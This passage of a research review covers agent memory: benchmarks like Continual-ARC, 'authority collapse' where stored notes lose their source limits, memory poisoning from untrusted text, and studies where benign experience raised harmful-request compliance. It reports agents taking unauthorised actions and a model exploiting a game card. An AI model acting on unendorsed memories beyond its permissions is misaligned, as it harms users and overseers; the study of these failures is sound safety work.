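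For agents that carry out tasks, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) trains a separate controller to choose memory operations. The controller sees a rough description of the situation, such as the type of goal, whether the agent has just repeated an action, and whether a plan from an earlier success exists. At the end of a task that took *T* steps out of a maximum of *T*max, its reward is

*r* = *r*_succ + λ · max(0, 1 − *T*/*T*max) after a success

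*r* = −*r*_fail + λ · max(0, 1 − *T*/*T*max) after a failure

Here *r*_succ is the reward for succeeding, *r*_fail is the penalty for failing, and λ sets how much speed matters. If *r*_succ and *r*_fail are both 1, λ is 0.5 and the limit is 50 steps, a success in 20 steps earns 1.3 and a success in 45 earns 1.05. A failure after 50 steps earns −1, but a failure after 20 earns −0.7, so the formula penalizes an agent slightly less if it gives up early.

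Every memory operation in a run contributes to this one number, much as one label covers a whole run in the logs that WikiTrace learns from. If the agent stores a useless note and succeeds anyway, the reward still counts in favour of storing it. Such errors can average out over many runs, but only if the same kinds of choice come up often.

Other systems therefore add rewards for the memory itself. *Agentic Memory* (2026) combines task success with scores for how the agent uses its context and for its stored entries, including the share labelled reusable and high-quality. It also rewards meaningful updates and deletions, to discourage stale entries. Rewarding such changes seems risky because rewording did damage in Zhang and colleagues' tests, though the risk depends largely on which changes count as meaningful.

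*TRUSTMEM* (2026) uses a separate verifier to score every change to the memory for safety. It also rewards compactness, measured as 1 minus the size of the final memory divided by the size of all the text it came from. An agent that turned 10,000 tokens into 1,000 would score 0.9, and one that copied everything would score zero. This reward would have penalised Sonnet 3.7 for its 413 files, but it would also penalise a complete log, which several storage-first systems used successfully.

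ElasticMem's results suggest that later success can be a useful training signal for choosing which stored memories to show an agent. Learning what to store is harder. The billing agent's note from Monday brings no reward until Thursday, so training has to include both sessions, and the test has to fail again in the second one. A memory manager trained on questions about conversations has no such cases in its training, so it may learn to keep a user's employer but not the time zone of a test machine.

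## Does memory make returning work cheaper? The Continual-ARC test

A test of whether a kept lesson helps also needs tasks that recur. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) builds such a test from ARC puzzles, the same kind of coloured-grid puzzle that Zhang and colleagues used. Each puzzle has a hidden rule to work out from examples. When a puzzle returns, a program generates a new grid, so the agent can reuse the old rule but not the old answer.

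### The price of a puzzle

An agent receives 200 grids one at a time, eight from each of 25 puzzles. A puzzle may return immediately or after more than a hundred other grids. Every grid starts a new session and comes with a label for its puzzle, so the agent doesn't have to recognise which rule applies. It can request demonstrations, each showing another grid from the same puzzle with its correct output. When it submits an answer, it learns only whether the answer is right. The test counts one unit for each demonstration and each wrong answer, up to eight of each. A grid that the agent never solves counts as the full 16 units, even if the agent requested no demonstrations.

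Suppose one rule is to turn the largest object blue. On the first visit, the agent requests two demonstrations, colours the wrong object, and then gets the right answer, for a total of three units. With no memory, it might use three units on each of the eight visits, or 24 in total. If it keeps the rule and trusts it, it uses three units on the first visit and none on the other seven. The difference of 21 units is the learnable budget, the most that any memory could save on this puzzle.

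Other memories would save part of it. If the harness keeps only the two demonstrations, the agent may still make its wrong guess each time. It then uses 3 + 7 × 1 = 10 units and saves 14 of the 21, or 67 percent. General advice to compare demonstrations carefully might prevent the wrong guess, but the agent would still request both demonstrations on every visit. It would use 3 + 7 × 2 = 17 units and save 33 percent.

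In general, if *C*₀ is the cost when the researchers wipe the memory before every grid, *C* the cost with memory, and *C*\* the cost with a perfect memory, then

share of learnable budget saved = (*C*₀ − *C*) / (*C*₀ − *C*\*)

A negative share means that the agent had to do more work with memory than without it. Lee and colleagues' Gain and Regression count only changes between success and failure, whereas this measure also counts work saved on puzzles the agent would have solved without memory. It leaves out computation, though, so a memory that adds 100,000 tokens to every prompt can still get a perfect score.

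### Three harnesses as shipped

Lenton and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in three publicly available harnesses, prime-agent, hermes-agent and openclaw, at three levels of reasoning effort. They told the agents that puzzles would return with new grids and that demonstrations cost money, but not what to store. Lenton's employer, Unify, builds agent systems, but none of these three.

For comparison, the researchers built two simple memories. One saves the demonstrations the model has bought and shows them again for free. The other is a program library. The model writes each rule as a Python program, and the library keeps the program if it reproduces the demonstrations and runs it first when the puzzle returns. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across harnesses and levels of effort.

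| Memory | Learnable budget saved (percent) |
|---|---|
| Harnesses as shipped | −15 to 4 |
| Harnesses asked to save anything useful | −22 to 50 |
| Harnesses told to keep one program per puzzle | 17 to 62 |
| Saved demonstrations only | 19 to 28 |
| Program library | 49 to 62 |

None of the scores for the harnesses as shipped was distinguishable from zero, and merely saving the demonstrations did better than any of them.

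In openclaw, the problem was the rule for promoting memories. An hourly review promotes a memory only if the agent's own searches have returned it at least three times, under three different queries. The agent hardly ever searched, so nothing qualified. The researchers also hadn't given the search feature a working configuration, and at low effort 10 of the 11 searches failed. But the review still promoted nothing in a shorter test with working search.

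In prime-agent, an entry survives the session only if the agent marks it as global. The harness's instructions explained this, but GPT-6 Luna never marked an entry as global in 600 sessions. This may be partly because the researchers' installation had disabled some of the harness's tools, including one for reviewing memory. When they repaired the installation and repeated some runs with another model, GLM-5.3 Flash, costs fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance.

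GLM-5.3 Flash did save its rules, and by the end it had written one in words for every puzzle. Its results in prime-agent match the case Lorica describes. On 154 of the 175 returns, the store already contained an entry for the puzzle. But the harness showed at most six entries and picked them without information about which puzzle came next, so it showed the relevant one only 40 times.

| Returns in prime-agent | Demonstrations bought per grid | Budget used (percent) |
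|---|---|---|
| Entry shown (40) | 0.88 | 10.6 |
| Entry stored but not shown (114) | 2.11 | 23.7 |
| Memory wiped (all returns) | 2.29 | 24.7 |

The 40 returns were not assigned at random, so their puzzles may have been easier. Still, the agent performed about as well without seeing its rule as it did with no memory, as one would expect if the rules were useful but the harness was failing to deliver them. Every grid had a label, so an easy fix would have been to read it before selecting the entry.

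### General advice from hermes-agent

At every effort level, hermes-agent loaded skill files, which are written instructions for later sessions, on at least 174 of the 175 returns. The files still saved nothing measurable. Most of them contained general advice about solving puzzles, but they did change the agent's behavior. At low effort, it ran code 2.7 times per grid, compared with 15.4 times when its memory was wiped, and it bought more demonstrations.

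At low effort only, hermes-agent also wrote files about particular puzzles. On 46 returns, it received material from memory that named the current puzzle. It solved 52 percent of those grids and used 72.7 percent of the budget. On the other 129 returns, it solved 81 percent and used 37.8 percent of the budget. Specific notes seem to have been worse than none.

Harder puzzles probably explain most of the difference. The harness reviews a session for lessons only after a turn with at least ten tool calls, so a puzzle that takes more work is more likely to get its own file. The agent can also write files at any time, but it may do so mainly for hard puzzles. Lenton and colleagues didn't adjust for difficulty.

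Average budget use over all 200 grids gives a rough check on how much harm the files did. With memory, hermes-agent used 45.7 percent of the budget, compared with 43.8 percent without it. If the whole 1.9-point increase came from those 46 returns, it would be about 8 points on each (1.9 × 200 / 46), far less than the 35-point gap. The files could have done more harm than this only if memory helped on other grids. These averages are also uncertain by about five points, so the files may have done no harm.

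### One runnable program per puzzle

Lenton and colleagues then specified exactly what the harnesses should keep. The agent had to write each rule as a program, check it against every demonstration it had received, save it in a folder, and run it first when the puzzle returned. This saved between 17 and 62 percent of the learnable budget compared with agents that followed the same procedure but lost their files before every grid. The gain therefore comes from keeping the programs, not just from solving puzzles more methodically.

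Unlike a rule in words, a program runs without interpretation, and the agent can test it on old demonstrations with little compute. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a similar change in an agent that plays puzzle games. An early version kept its memory as prose and listed a guess about a move limit under "confirmed mechanics". A later version wrote its rules as scripts and ran them against the game's recorded history, where a mismatch showed that a rule needed revision.

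But the instructions also told the agent where to find its programs, and this may have mattered as much as their form. When the researchers asked openclaw to save anything useful, it wrote up to 84 notes in a run, many named after a puzzle. It read a note about the current puzzle only once in the 329 returns for which records survive. With the detailed instructions, all three harnesses opened the right program before their first action on at least 75 percent of returns. An experiment that stored written rules in the same folder would separate the two effects.

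The benefit also depended on the model. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, saved nothing measurable with the same instructions. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, worked on a harder set of puzzles at what amounted to low reasoning effort. It saved 4 percent of the learnable budget as shipped, which could be chance, and 66 percent with the instructions. Lenton and colleagues didn't test the strongest Claude models, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's finding that those models choose useful notes on their own.

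ARC puzzles suit programs unusually well because each has an exact rule, a label, and demonstrations that can reveal a mistake. The billing agent could keep a script that sets the time zone and runs the invoice test. But it would have to recognise that Thursday's failure has the same cause as Monday's, and it would have no demonstrations for checking whether the script was still appropriate.

### New puzzles

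After the 200 grids, the researchers froze each system and tested it on 100 new puzzles. Programs for the old puzzles didn't measurably reduce the cost of solving the new ones. GLM-5.3 Flash's ordinary notes in prime-agent reduced the cost by about 8 percent, averaged over three runs. This was the largest benefit from notes or programs that held up in repeated testing.

In principle, a program library could help with new puzzles, because many ARC rules are made of the same operations, such as moving an object or filling an area. Lenton and colleagues told GLM-5.3 Flash to build its programs from small shared functions. By the end its library had 75 functions, but 21 of the 25 programs each just called a function containing the entire solution to a single puzzle. Only one function, which finds the background colour, appeared in two programs.

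The researchers also tried giving the model the 131 ready-made functions used to build the old puzzles. The model used them on fewer than one grid in ten and saved nothing. The lack of savings is partly because functions can't replace demonstrations, which the agent must still obtain to learn a new puzzle's rule.

### Training the model instead of keeping notes

In another experiment, Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B during the sequence using a method called DAgger. Qwen played in prime-agent, and at each point a teacher model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote the move it would have made. Training then made Qwen more likely to choose similar moves. The changes went into an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights used alongside the original ones.

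The researchers also gave Qwen memories written by the same teacher. The table shows how much cost fell on new grids from the 25 old puzzles and on the 100 new puzzles, each compared with the same system before it learned anything.

| What Qwen3.5-9B could use | Old puzzles (percent) | New puzzles (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1 | −1 |
| The teacher's programs and notes, with instructions for using them | 34 | −5 |
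| All the teacher's saved files, always in the prompt | 64 | 2 |
| Trained weights | 57 | 29 |
| Program library | 65 | 3 |

On old puzzles, training had no advantage over putting all the teacher's files in the prompt, although those files took up about 89,000 tokens. Only training helped on new puzzles. The trained model solved 47 to 52 of the 100 in each test, while untrained Qwen solved 13 to 26 in the same harness.

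Some of this improvement came from learning to operate the harness. Untrained Qwen often failed to write a move in a form the harness could read, and it did better in a simple loop without the harness. In that loop it solved about a third of the new puzzles and used roughly 73 percent of the budget. The trained model used 60 percent, or about 17 percent less. This improvement is smaller than 29 percent, but it suggests that Qwen also got better at the puzzles.

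The notes and the weights weren't based on quite the same information. Training used 21,047 of the teacher's replies, including its reasoning, totaling 162 times the length of Qwen's context window, while the files contained only what the teacher had saved. The researchers also had the teacher write Qwen a letter with whatever would help most on future puzzles, including new ones, but it didn't help on new puzzles either.

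A developer can read a stored program but not what the adapter learned about one puzzle, and can undo that learning only crudely. The researchers saved the adapter from every stage of training, so they can restore Qwen to any stage, but this discards everything it learned afterwards. To remove a single bad lesson, they would probably have to delete the runs it came from and train again, whereas they could just delete a bad program if no other program depended on it.

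Training also needs the raw logs, because each stage reuses all the earlier games. That reuse is presumably why Qwen showed no measurable forgetting of puzzles it hadn't practised for a long time. The computing and the teacher's replies cost about $1,250 for the 200 grids. Only 25 of the 177 training stages changed the adapter, because the others didn't improve results on games set aside for checking. Two methods that didn't rely on imitating the teacher's replies in this way failed, one of them because Qwen learned only from its own wins and had too few.

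### Other tests of learning over a sequence

Memory had similarly limited effects in other kinds of work. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) arranged coding, research and reasoning tasks into controlled sequences, where later tasks reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, and naive sequences, where such reuse isn't guaranteed. Differences between memory designs showed up in the controlled sequences but mostly not in the naive ones. On naive sequences and held-out tasks, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made results worse. A company whose jobs have little in common should therefore expect less from memory than a test built around reuse would suggest.

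*Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the source of Anthropic's database test, also measures each system's gain over a no-memory baseline. A large gain on its leaderboard, published by Snorkel AI, can be misleading. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 0.224, while keeping the earlier tasks in the prompt gained 0.189. But Mem0's average final score was lower, at 0.148 against 0.189, so its larger gain seems to reflect a weaker start. The same can happen in Continual-ARC, as with untrained Qwen in the harness, so readers need to consider the budgets alongside the shares saved.

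Results have changed quickly on *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a test from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. An agent repeatedly plays the opening part of an obscure board game with 21 objectives and can take notes between games. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 games. Epoch AI later introduced a learning score, which is the number of extra objectives an agent achieves with ten games instead of two, counting the better of its last two games. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained between two and three.

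Total scores have also risen, but that isn't the same as learning from practice. GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped largely because it found how to exploit one powerful card, which Epoch AI then removed from the game. The learning score is better evidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the notes because agents also carry information forward in automatic summaries of their earlier play.

An outside audit in July found that the agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether models will do this without being told.

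## When a stored note gains more authority than its source

The programs that agents kept in Continual-ARC could be wrong, but they couldn't give an agent permission to act, as notes in a working system can. Suppose the billing agent reads three messages in one week. A colleague guesses that a customer has moved to Leeds. A manager asks what would happen if the company waived that customer's late fees. A developer lets the agent release one urgent fix without the usual review. A model then summarises the week as "The customer lives in Leeds", "Late fees are waived for this customer" and "Fixes don't need a review". Months later, the agent could send an invoice to the wrong city, cancel a fee and release unreviewed code, all with apparent support from its memory.

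*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authority collapse" for cases where a model writes a claim into memory but drops the information about its source that limited how the agent could use it. Repeated rewriting can remove a lesson's conditions in a similar way, but authority collapse can happen the first time a model writes the note, even when the claim is true. For example, a calendar may correctly show that Tuesday afternoon is free, but that doesn't mean the user wants a meeting then.

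### The same claim from two sources

Zhan and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, from 50 customer-service conversations about flights, shopping and telecoms. They added seven kinds of claim to each conversation, one at a time, and wrote two versions for each claim, making 350 pairs. In one version the user states the claim, and in the other it comes from a tool, a document or the assistant and the user never confirms it.

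In one pair, the user asks about an airline's cancellation policy, and the agent is told that the user lives in Asterhaven, an invented city, either by the user or by a third-party report that the policy lookup returns. A later task requires the user's home city, but the request doesn't include it. The agent should fill in Asterhaven only if the user supplied it.

Other claims in the benchmark include a procedure from a document, which could become a standing rule, and a suggestion by the assistant, which could become the user's decision. The benchmark includes no hypotheticals or one-off permissions, so it covers only the first of the billing agent's three mistakes.

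The study tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories, each with seven models. Five of the sets were adapted from Mem0 (two versions), LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, and the other two were written for the study. It didn't run the full products, which may have other checks.

Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. In the remaining one, the model stored none of the unconfirmed claims. The table shows the percentage of unconfirmed claims with each outcome, averaged over the seven sets of instructions.

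| Model | Stored without the limits of its source | Stored with its source | Not stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 88.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.0 | 6.7 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.4 | 7.2 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.2 | 3.6 | 76.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.7 | 16.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.5 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 | 9.0 | 60.6 |
| Average | 17.8 | 8.2 | 74.0 |

A claim's source affected whether the models stored it. They stored 61.5 percent of users' claims but only 26.0 percent of unconfirmed ones. When they stored an unconfirmed claim, they lost its source about two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.5 looks safest mainly because it stored so little, and it still lost the source of nearly half the unconfirmed claims it kept.

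### Instructions to preserve the source

To measure the effect of better instructions, Zhan and colleagues marked the claim in each conversation and told the models to store it. The models now stored 83.5 percent of the unconfirmed claims, and 55.8 percent of all unconfirmed claims were stored without the limits of their source. When the researchers also told the models to preserve who said something and whether it was uncertain, hypothetical or unconfirmed, the share stored without those limits fell to 9.9 percent, although the models stored almost as many claims as before.

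Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in the models. That fits the result for GPT-5.4 mini, which still lost the source of 29.7 percent of the claims, but not the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini lost the source of 56.3 percent of the claims under ordinary instructions, the worst of any model, but improved to 0.6 percent.

The ordinary instructions also affected how often the models lost the source of unconfirmed claims they stored. With LangMem's instructions, which tell the model to qualify uncertain or reported information, the models lost the source of 47 percent of these claims. With one of the researchers' own sets, which tells the model not to add information about where a memory came from, they lost the source of 96 percent.

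Labeling a memory with its source doesn't guarantee that the agent will take the source into account. In another test, Zhan and colleagues gave agents a stored claim directly, along with the later task. Some agents also saw a label. "Authorized" meant that the user had stated or endorsed the claim, "Attested" that the assistant had asserted it, and "Unendorsed" that it came from a tool. An unendorsed claim couldn't settle a detail of an important action without confirmation. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent took the action.

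| What the agent saw | Without the user's authority | With the user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| The claim and a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| The claim with a correct label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| The claim with its source in words and a correct label | 2.7 | 53.9 |
| The claim, always labelled "Unendorsed" | 5.1 | 5.1 |

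The two figures in the first row had to be nearly equal, because the agent saw the same text in both cases. The third row is more worrying, because agents read that a third party had reported something and often acted on it anyway. Labels worked much better, but the prompts with labels also explained what each label allowed, while the prompts that stated the source in words gave no such rules. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the rules.

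In an end-to-end test, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and later carried out the tasks. Qwen3.7-Max identified the message behind each memory, and a fixed rule labelled the memory according to who spoke that message. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while correct actions went from 139 to 140. Because the 350 cases came from only 50 conversations, the true rate of unauthorised actions could be as high as 7 percent.

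The fixed rule treats whatever a user says as authorised. It would probably not have stopped two of the billing agent's mistakes, because the manager and the developer are both users. A label would have to record what the speaker meant, as well as who spoke, to catch those mistakes.

### Harmless experience and unsafe behaviour

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) found that experience from harmless tasks can make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests. The agents collected experience only from such tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and stored it using Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank. The researchers then gave them harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged whether the agents carried them out.

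With Agent Workflow Memory, all seven models carried out a larger share of harmful requests on all three safety tests, with increases of 1.8 to 14 percentage points. On one of the web tests, GPT-4o's share rose from 37 to 50 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17 to 23 percent, though both models are now old.

With experience from ReasoningBank in its prompt, GPT-4o carried out 51 percent of the harmful requests on the same web test. When the researchers replaced that experience with an equally long expansion of the instructions, it carried out 38 percent, about the same as with no memory, so the longer prompt didn't cause the increase.

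Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the fact that successful runs show how to finish a task but never when to refuse one. However, some of the increase reflects greater skill. In the household tasks, 18 to 39 percent of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, happened because past examples helped the agent write its actions in the right format. Without memory, it had presumably tried the harmful task and failed.

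When the researchers added examples of refusals to memory, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless tasks. A promotion gate that tests a lesson only on ordinary work, as Cortex's does, wouldn't detect that the lesson makes an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests. The tests would also need to include requests that the agent should refuse.

Text from untrusted sources, such as web pages and emails, can also persist in memory and influence later sessions.

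### Who decides what becomes a rule

Promoting a note can give it power over later actions, so somebody should be responsible for that decision, but often nobody has made it. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 memories from real use, which found that the system had created 96 percent of them without the user's authorisation.

In their survey of 435 works, only 72 address authority, meaning what permits a record to influence an action. That is the fewest for any of the six properties they coded. Audit appears in 88 works and forgetting in 66. They aimed most of their search rounds at such topics, so these numbers probably don't understate the share. But the share of works that deal with forgetting, audit or rollback rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 46 percent in 2026.

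Zhan and colleagues treat the permissions attached to each label as a policy that the agent's deployer must set. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping such a policy in a file and recording which version applied to each request. An auditor could then identify which rule let a note through, and the company could name a person responsible for that rule.

### What each safeguard would catch

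The note "Fixes don't need a review" shows what the proposed safeguards can and can't do.

A provenance record would link the note to the developer's message and the time it was sent. Anyone who followed the link would see that the permission covered one urgent fix. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also proposes recording whether each entry came from a person, a document or the model's own inference, and keeping some inferences out of memory, such as a guess that a user is "probably junior".

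A harness could also demand stronger evidence for permissions and identity than for technical facts. The agent can check the note about the time zone by rerunning the invoice test, but it can't find out whether it may skip reviews by skipping one. A sensible rule would require an explicit statement from someone entitled to give a standing permission. Ding and colleagues would also never let a permission widen without a new decision, so permission to skip review for one fix couldn't become permission to skip it for fixes in general.

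An expiry date would end the permission when the urgent release was over. The harness has to check the date when the agent stores the note and again when it acts, because the permission can expire in between. Expiry doesn't correct a note that was wrong from the start, and it can discard sound knowledge, such as the note about the time zone.

Human approval would let the developer reject the note before it took effect. Approval can also come later. Under Zhan and colleagues' policy, the agent may keep an unendorsed claim as background but must ask before taking a protected action based on it.

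A version history keeps the old wording whenever a note changes. It wouldn't prevent the mistake, but it would show when the note lost its restriction to one fix and which later notes might repeat the error.

Rollback goes further by undoing what the bad note caused. This requires a link from every action to the notes behind it, so that the company can find each release that skipped its review. Restoring the old note is easier than reversing the actions. The company can withdraw a release, but it can't unsend an email, and it may have to correct a payment with a second one. Ding and colleagues also warn that rollback can cause new damage. For example, an agent restored to an earlier state may word a payment request slightly differently and pay twice. None of the 27 works on rollback in their survey reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes.

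Several assistants already let users view, edit and delete memories, according to the public documentation that Ding and colleagues reviewed. But these controls rarely show which memories came from others, which permissions applied when the system wrote them, or how to reverse an action that a memory influenced.

### Personal data in a derived lesson

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with conditions and exceptions, to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". *Forget the Lineage* (2026) points out that an agent can easily delete a message, but it is difficult to delete what the agent has inferred from it. The GDPR dates from 2016 and doesn't mention agent memory. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and a company has to apply that definition to the lessons its agent has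 stored.

Suppose a customer asks the billing company to erase her data, and the agent has drawn two lessons from a run that involved her account. One is that she pays late because of medical bills. That lesson is personal data even if she never said it in those words, so deleting her messages isn't enough. The other is to set the time zone before running the invoice test. It contains nothing about her, so the GDPR's definition of personal data doesn't seem to cover it. But if the company deletes the log of the run, the agent can no longer do what WikiTrace's agent would do and check that lesson against its source.

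*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion more strictly, as removing the matching content and everything derived from it, so both lessons would be deleted. This definition is simpler to enforce because nobody has to judge whether a lesson still reveals something about the customer, but it probably requires deleting more than the law does.

Either way, a request has to reach many places. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists the conversation history, the memory and its summaries, cached answers, and documents and their embeddings. The process does not extend to the model's weights, so the book advises against training on such data.

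Some memory systems can't delete a note when a user asks them to. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests requests to forget something, made in ordinary conversation. One system, A-MEM, can overwrite a note but not delete it. Requests to replace information nearly always worked, but most requests to delete information left it in place.

Deletion also conflicts with version history, because records can't be erased from a log that nobody can alter. *Forget the Lineage* handles this by encrypting the records and destroying the keys to a deleted message and everything derived from it. The encrypted text remains, even in backups, but nobody can read it.

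### Labour and lost learning

That method can destroy a great deal of useful memory. To guarantee erasure, it assumes that a memory may derive from any message the model had in its prompt when it wrote the memory. If users erase a fraction *p* of all messages, and the model had *f* messages in its prompt, the memory's chance of surviving is about

(1 − *p*)^*f*

If users erase 1 percent of messages and the system deletes every memory written from an erased message, a memory written from four messages has a 96 percent chance of surviving, while a summary of 200 has a 13 percent chance. *Forget the Lineage* therefore recommends giving the model little text at a time. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' evidence that models write better lessons when they can compare many runs at once. A looser rule deletes only the memories that the system attributes to the erased message. It preserves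 more memories, but a company that uses it can't promise that all derived data is gone.

Human approval takes time. In Zhan and colleagues' test of the whole process, the model wrote 4,453 memories from 700 conversations. At 30 seconds per memory, a reviewer would need about 37 hours to check them all. Reviewing only the 900 that the system labelled as coming from the assistant or a tool would take 7.5 hours, but 26 memories wrongly labelled "Authorized" would go unreviewed. The labelling used about 6,500 tokens per conversation, compared with roughly 8,000 for writing the memories.

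Blanket caution requires no reviewer but can make memory useless. When Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the most restrictive label found in its conversation, the agent took none of the 59 unauthorised actions and none of the 139 correct ones. However, the benchmark counts asking the user a question as a failure. In real use, the agent could have asked for the missing detail, and one short answer would have let it take many of the correct actions.

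## Calculating what a memory is worth

A company that pays someone to check its agent's memories, or deletes some at a user's request, has to weigh that cost against what the memories are worth. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to define this worth and work out when it justifies the cost. Eight of the nine authors work for MemTensor, which builds memory systems, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

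### Value as avoided loss

Loss is a number for how badly a task goes, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Expected loss is the average loss over all the tasks that might come up, weighted by how likely each one is. A memory's worth is how much it lowers expected loss. If an agent gets 30 percent of its tasks wrong without a note and 20 percent wrong with it, the note is worth 0.1 per task. Continual-ARC's saved budget is a similar measure, with demonstrations and wrong answers as the loss.

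The same memory can be worth more to one agent than to another. Lin and colleagues therefore distinguish the actual agent from an ideal one, which makes the best possible use of whatever it has, within set limits on tools and computing. Let *H* be the full history, *M* the stored memory, and *R* the expected loss. Then

potential value = *R*_ideal(nothing) − *R*_ideal(*H*)

retained value = *R*_ideal(nothing) − *R*_ideal(*M*)

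realized value = *R*_actual(nothing) − *R*_actual(*M*)

The difference between potential and retained value is what the harness lost by storing *M* instead of *H*. Retained value can't exceed potential value as long as the ideal agent has enough computing power to produce *M* from *H* by itself. Realized value is negative when old records mislead the agent, and it can exceed retained value if the actual agent, without memory, makes a mistake that an ideal agent would not. This is another reason to look at final scores as well as gains. Mem0's gain on Continual Learning Bench, for example, was large but started from a weak score.

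### Two facts for three projects

In Lin and colleagues' main example, an agent resumes work on three projects called Quince, Rue and Verbena. There is a 1/2 chance that Quince's code is finished and, independently, a 1/2 chance that Rue's audit receipt is valid. The agent should release Verbena only if the code is finished and the receipt is valid. The loss from a wrong decision is 1/4 for Quince, 1/4 for Rue and 1/2 for Verbena.

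With no memory, even an ideal agent can only guess about Quince and Rue, so it is wrong half the time. Its best choice for Verbena is to hold it back, which is wrong one time in four. The table shows the lowest possible expected loss.

| Facts available | Quince | Rue | Verbena | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Quince's code only | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

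Knowing about Quince's code doesn't reduce the expected loss on Verbena. If the code is unfinished, the agent knows to hold the release. If the code is finished, the right choice depends on the receipt, and either choice is wrong half the time. The expected loss is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, the same as before.

The history contains both facts, so it is worth 3/8 − 0 = 3/8. A memory with only the fact about Quince is worth 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8, which is 1/4 less because it leaves out the receipt.

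Now suppose the actual agent follows a default plan whenever either fact is missing. It treats the code as unfinished and the receipt as invalid, and it holds the release. Its expected loss is 3/8 with or without the saved fact, so the memory's realized value is zero. Saving the receipt as well would fix this, and so would teaching the agent to use one fact without the other.

Experiments can show roughly where a real agent loses value, although nobody can calculate an ideal agent's loss in practice. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, gave two small, old models the right item from the memory, then the original event, and measured how much each raised accuracy. When the memory consisted of notes written by a model, 80 percent of the lost accuracy came from what the notes left out. Failures to retrieve the right piece accounted for 81 percent of the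 loss when the memory consisted of unaltered pieces of the history.

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested GPT-5-mini on LoCoMo, combining three ways of writing memories with three ways of searching them. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1 to 77.2 percent across search methods and from about 66 to 73 percent across writing methods. On only 4 to 8 percent of questions, GPT-5-mini was given a relevant memory and still answered wrongly, so a model that used retrieved memories better would have gained little on this test. This result doesn't extend to rules that an agent has to apply without being asked, which BRIDGE's model often failed to apply even when it had them.

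### An archive the agent can reread

Suppose the harness saves only the fact about Quince but keeps Rue's receipt in an archive. Reading the receipt adds a penalty of 1/4, and keeping the archive adds a penalty of 1/32. These penalties are in the same units as loss, so somebody has to decide how many tokens or minutes are as bad as a given mistake.

If Quince's code is unfinished, the receipt can improve only the decision about Rue. Reading it then reduces the average loss by 1/8, which is less than the loss that reading adds. If the code is finished, the receipt also settles whether to release Verbena, and the reduction rises to 3/8. An ideal agent should therefore read the receipt only when the code is finished.

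| Policy | Mistakes | Reading | Keeping the archive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No archive | 8/32 | 0 | 0 | 8/32 |
| Always read | 0 | 8/32 | 1/32 | 9/32 |
| Read only if the code is finished | 2/32 | 4/32 | 1/32 | 7/32 |

The archive is worth 1/32 to an agent that reads it selectively, but an agent that always reads it would be better off without it. In general, if *G* is the loss that reading would avoid in a given situation, *c* the price of reading and *c*₀ the price of keeping the archive, then

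value of the archive = average of max(0, *G* − *c*) − *c*₀

Here *G* exceeds *c* half the time, by 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8, so the value is 1/16 − 1/32 = 1/32. With these numbers, the archive isn't worth keeping if more than one read in six fails.

WikiTrace's agent reads selectively too, although it follows written instructions instead of calculating.

A note that points to a source can be valuable even if it contains no information about the answer. Suppose the answer is in one of four files, and the agent has to open them to find out which. It will open 2.5 files on average, but only one if it has a note of the right file's name. A memory system that ranked notes by how much they reveal about the answer would score this note zero.

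An archive of the original history also makes it possible to repair a faulty memory. Goyal and Ray had one model take over another's notes and tried to bring its accuracy to at least 90 percent of what it achieved with its own notes. Rewriting the old notes failed for all 48 of their artificial histories. Rebuilding them from the original history succeeded for 34 of the 48 in one direction of the swap.

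### Corrections and their side effects

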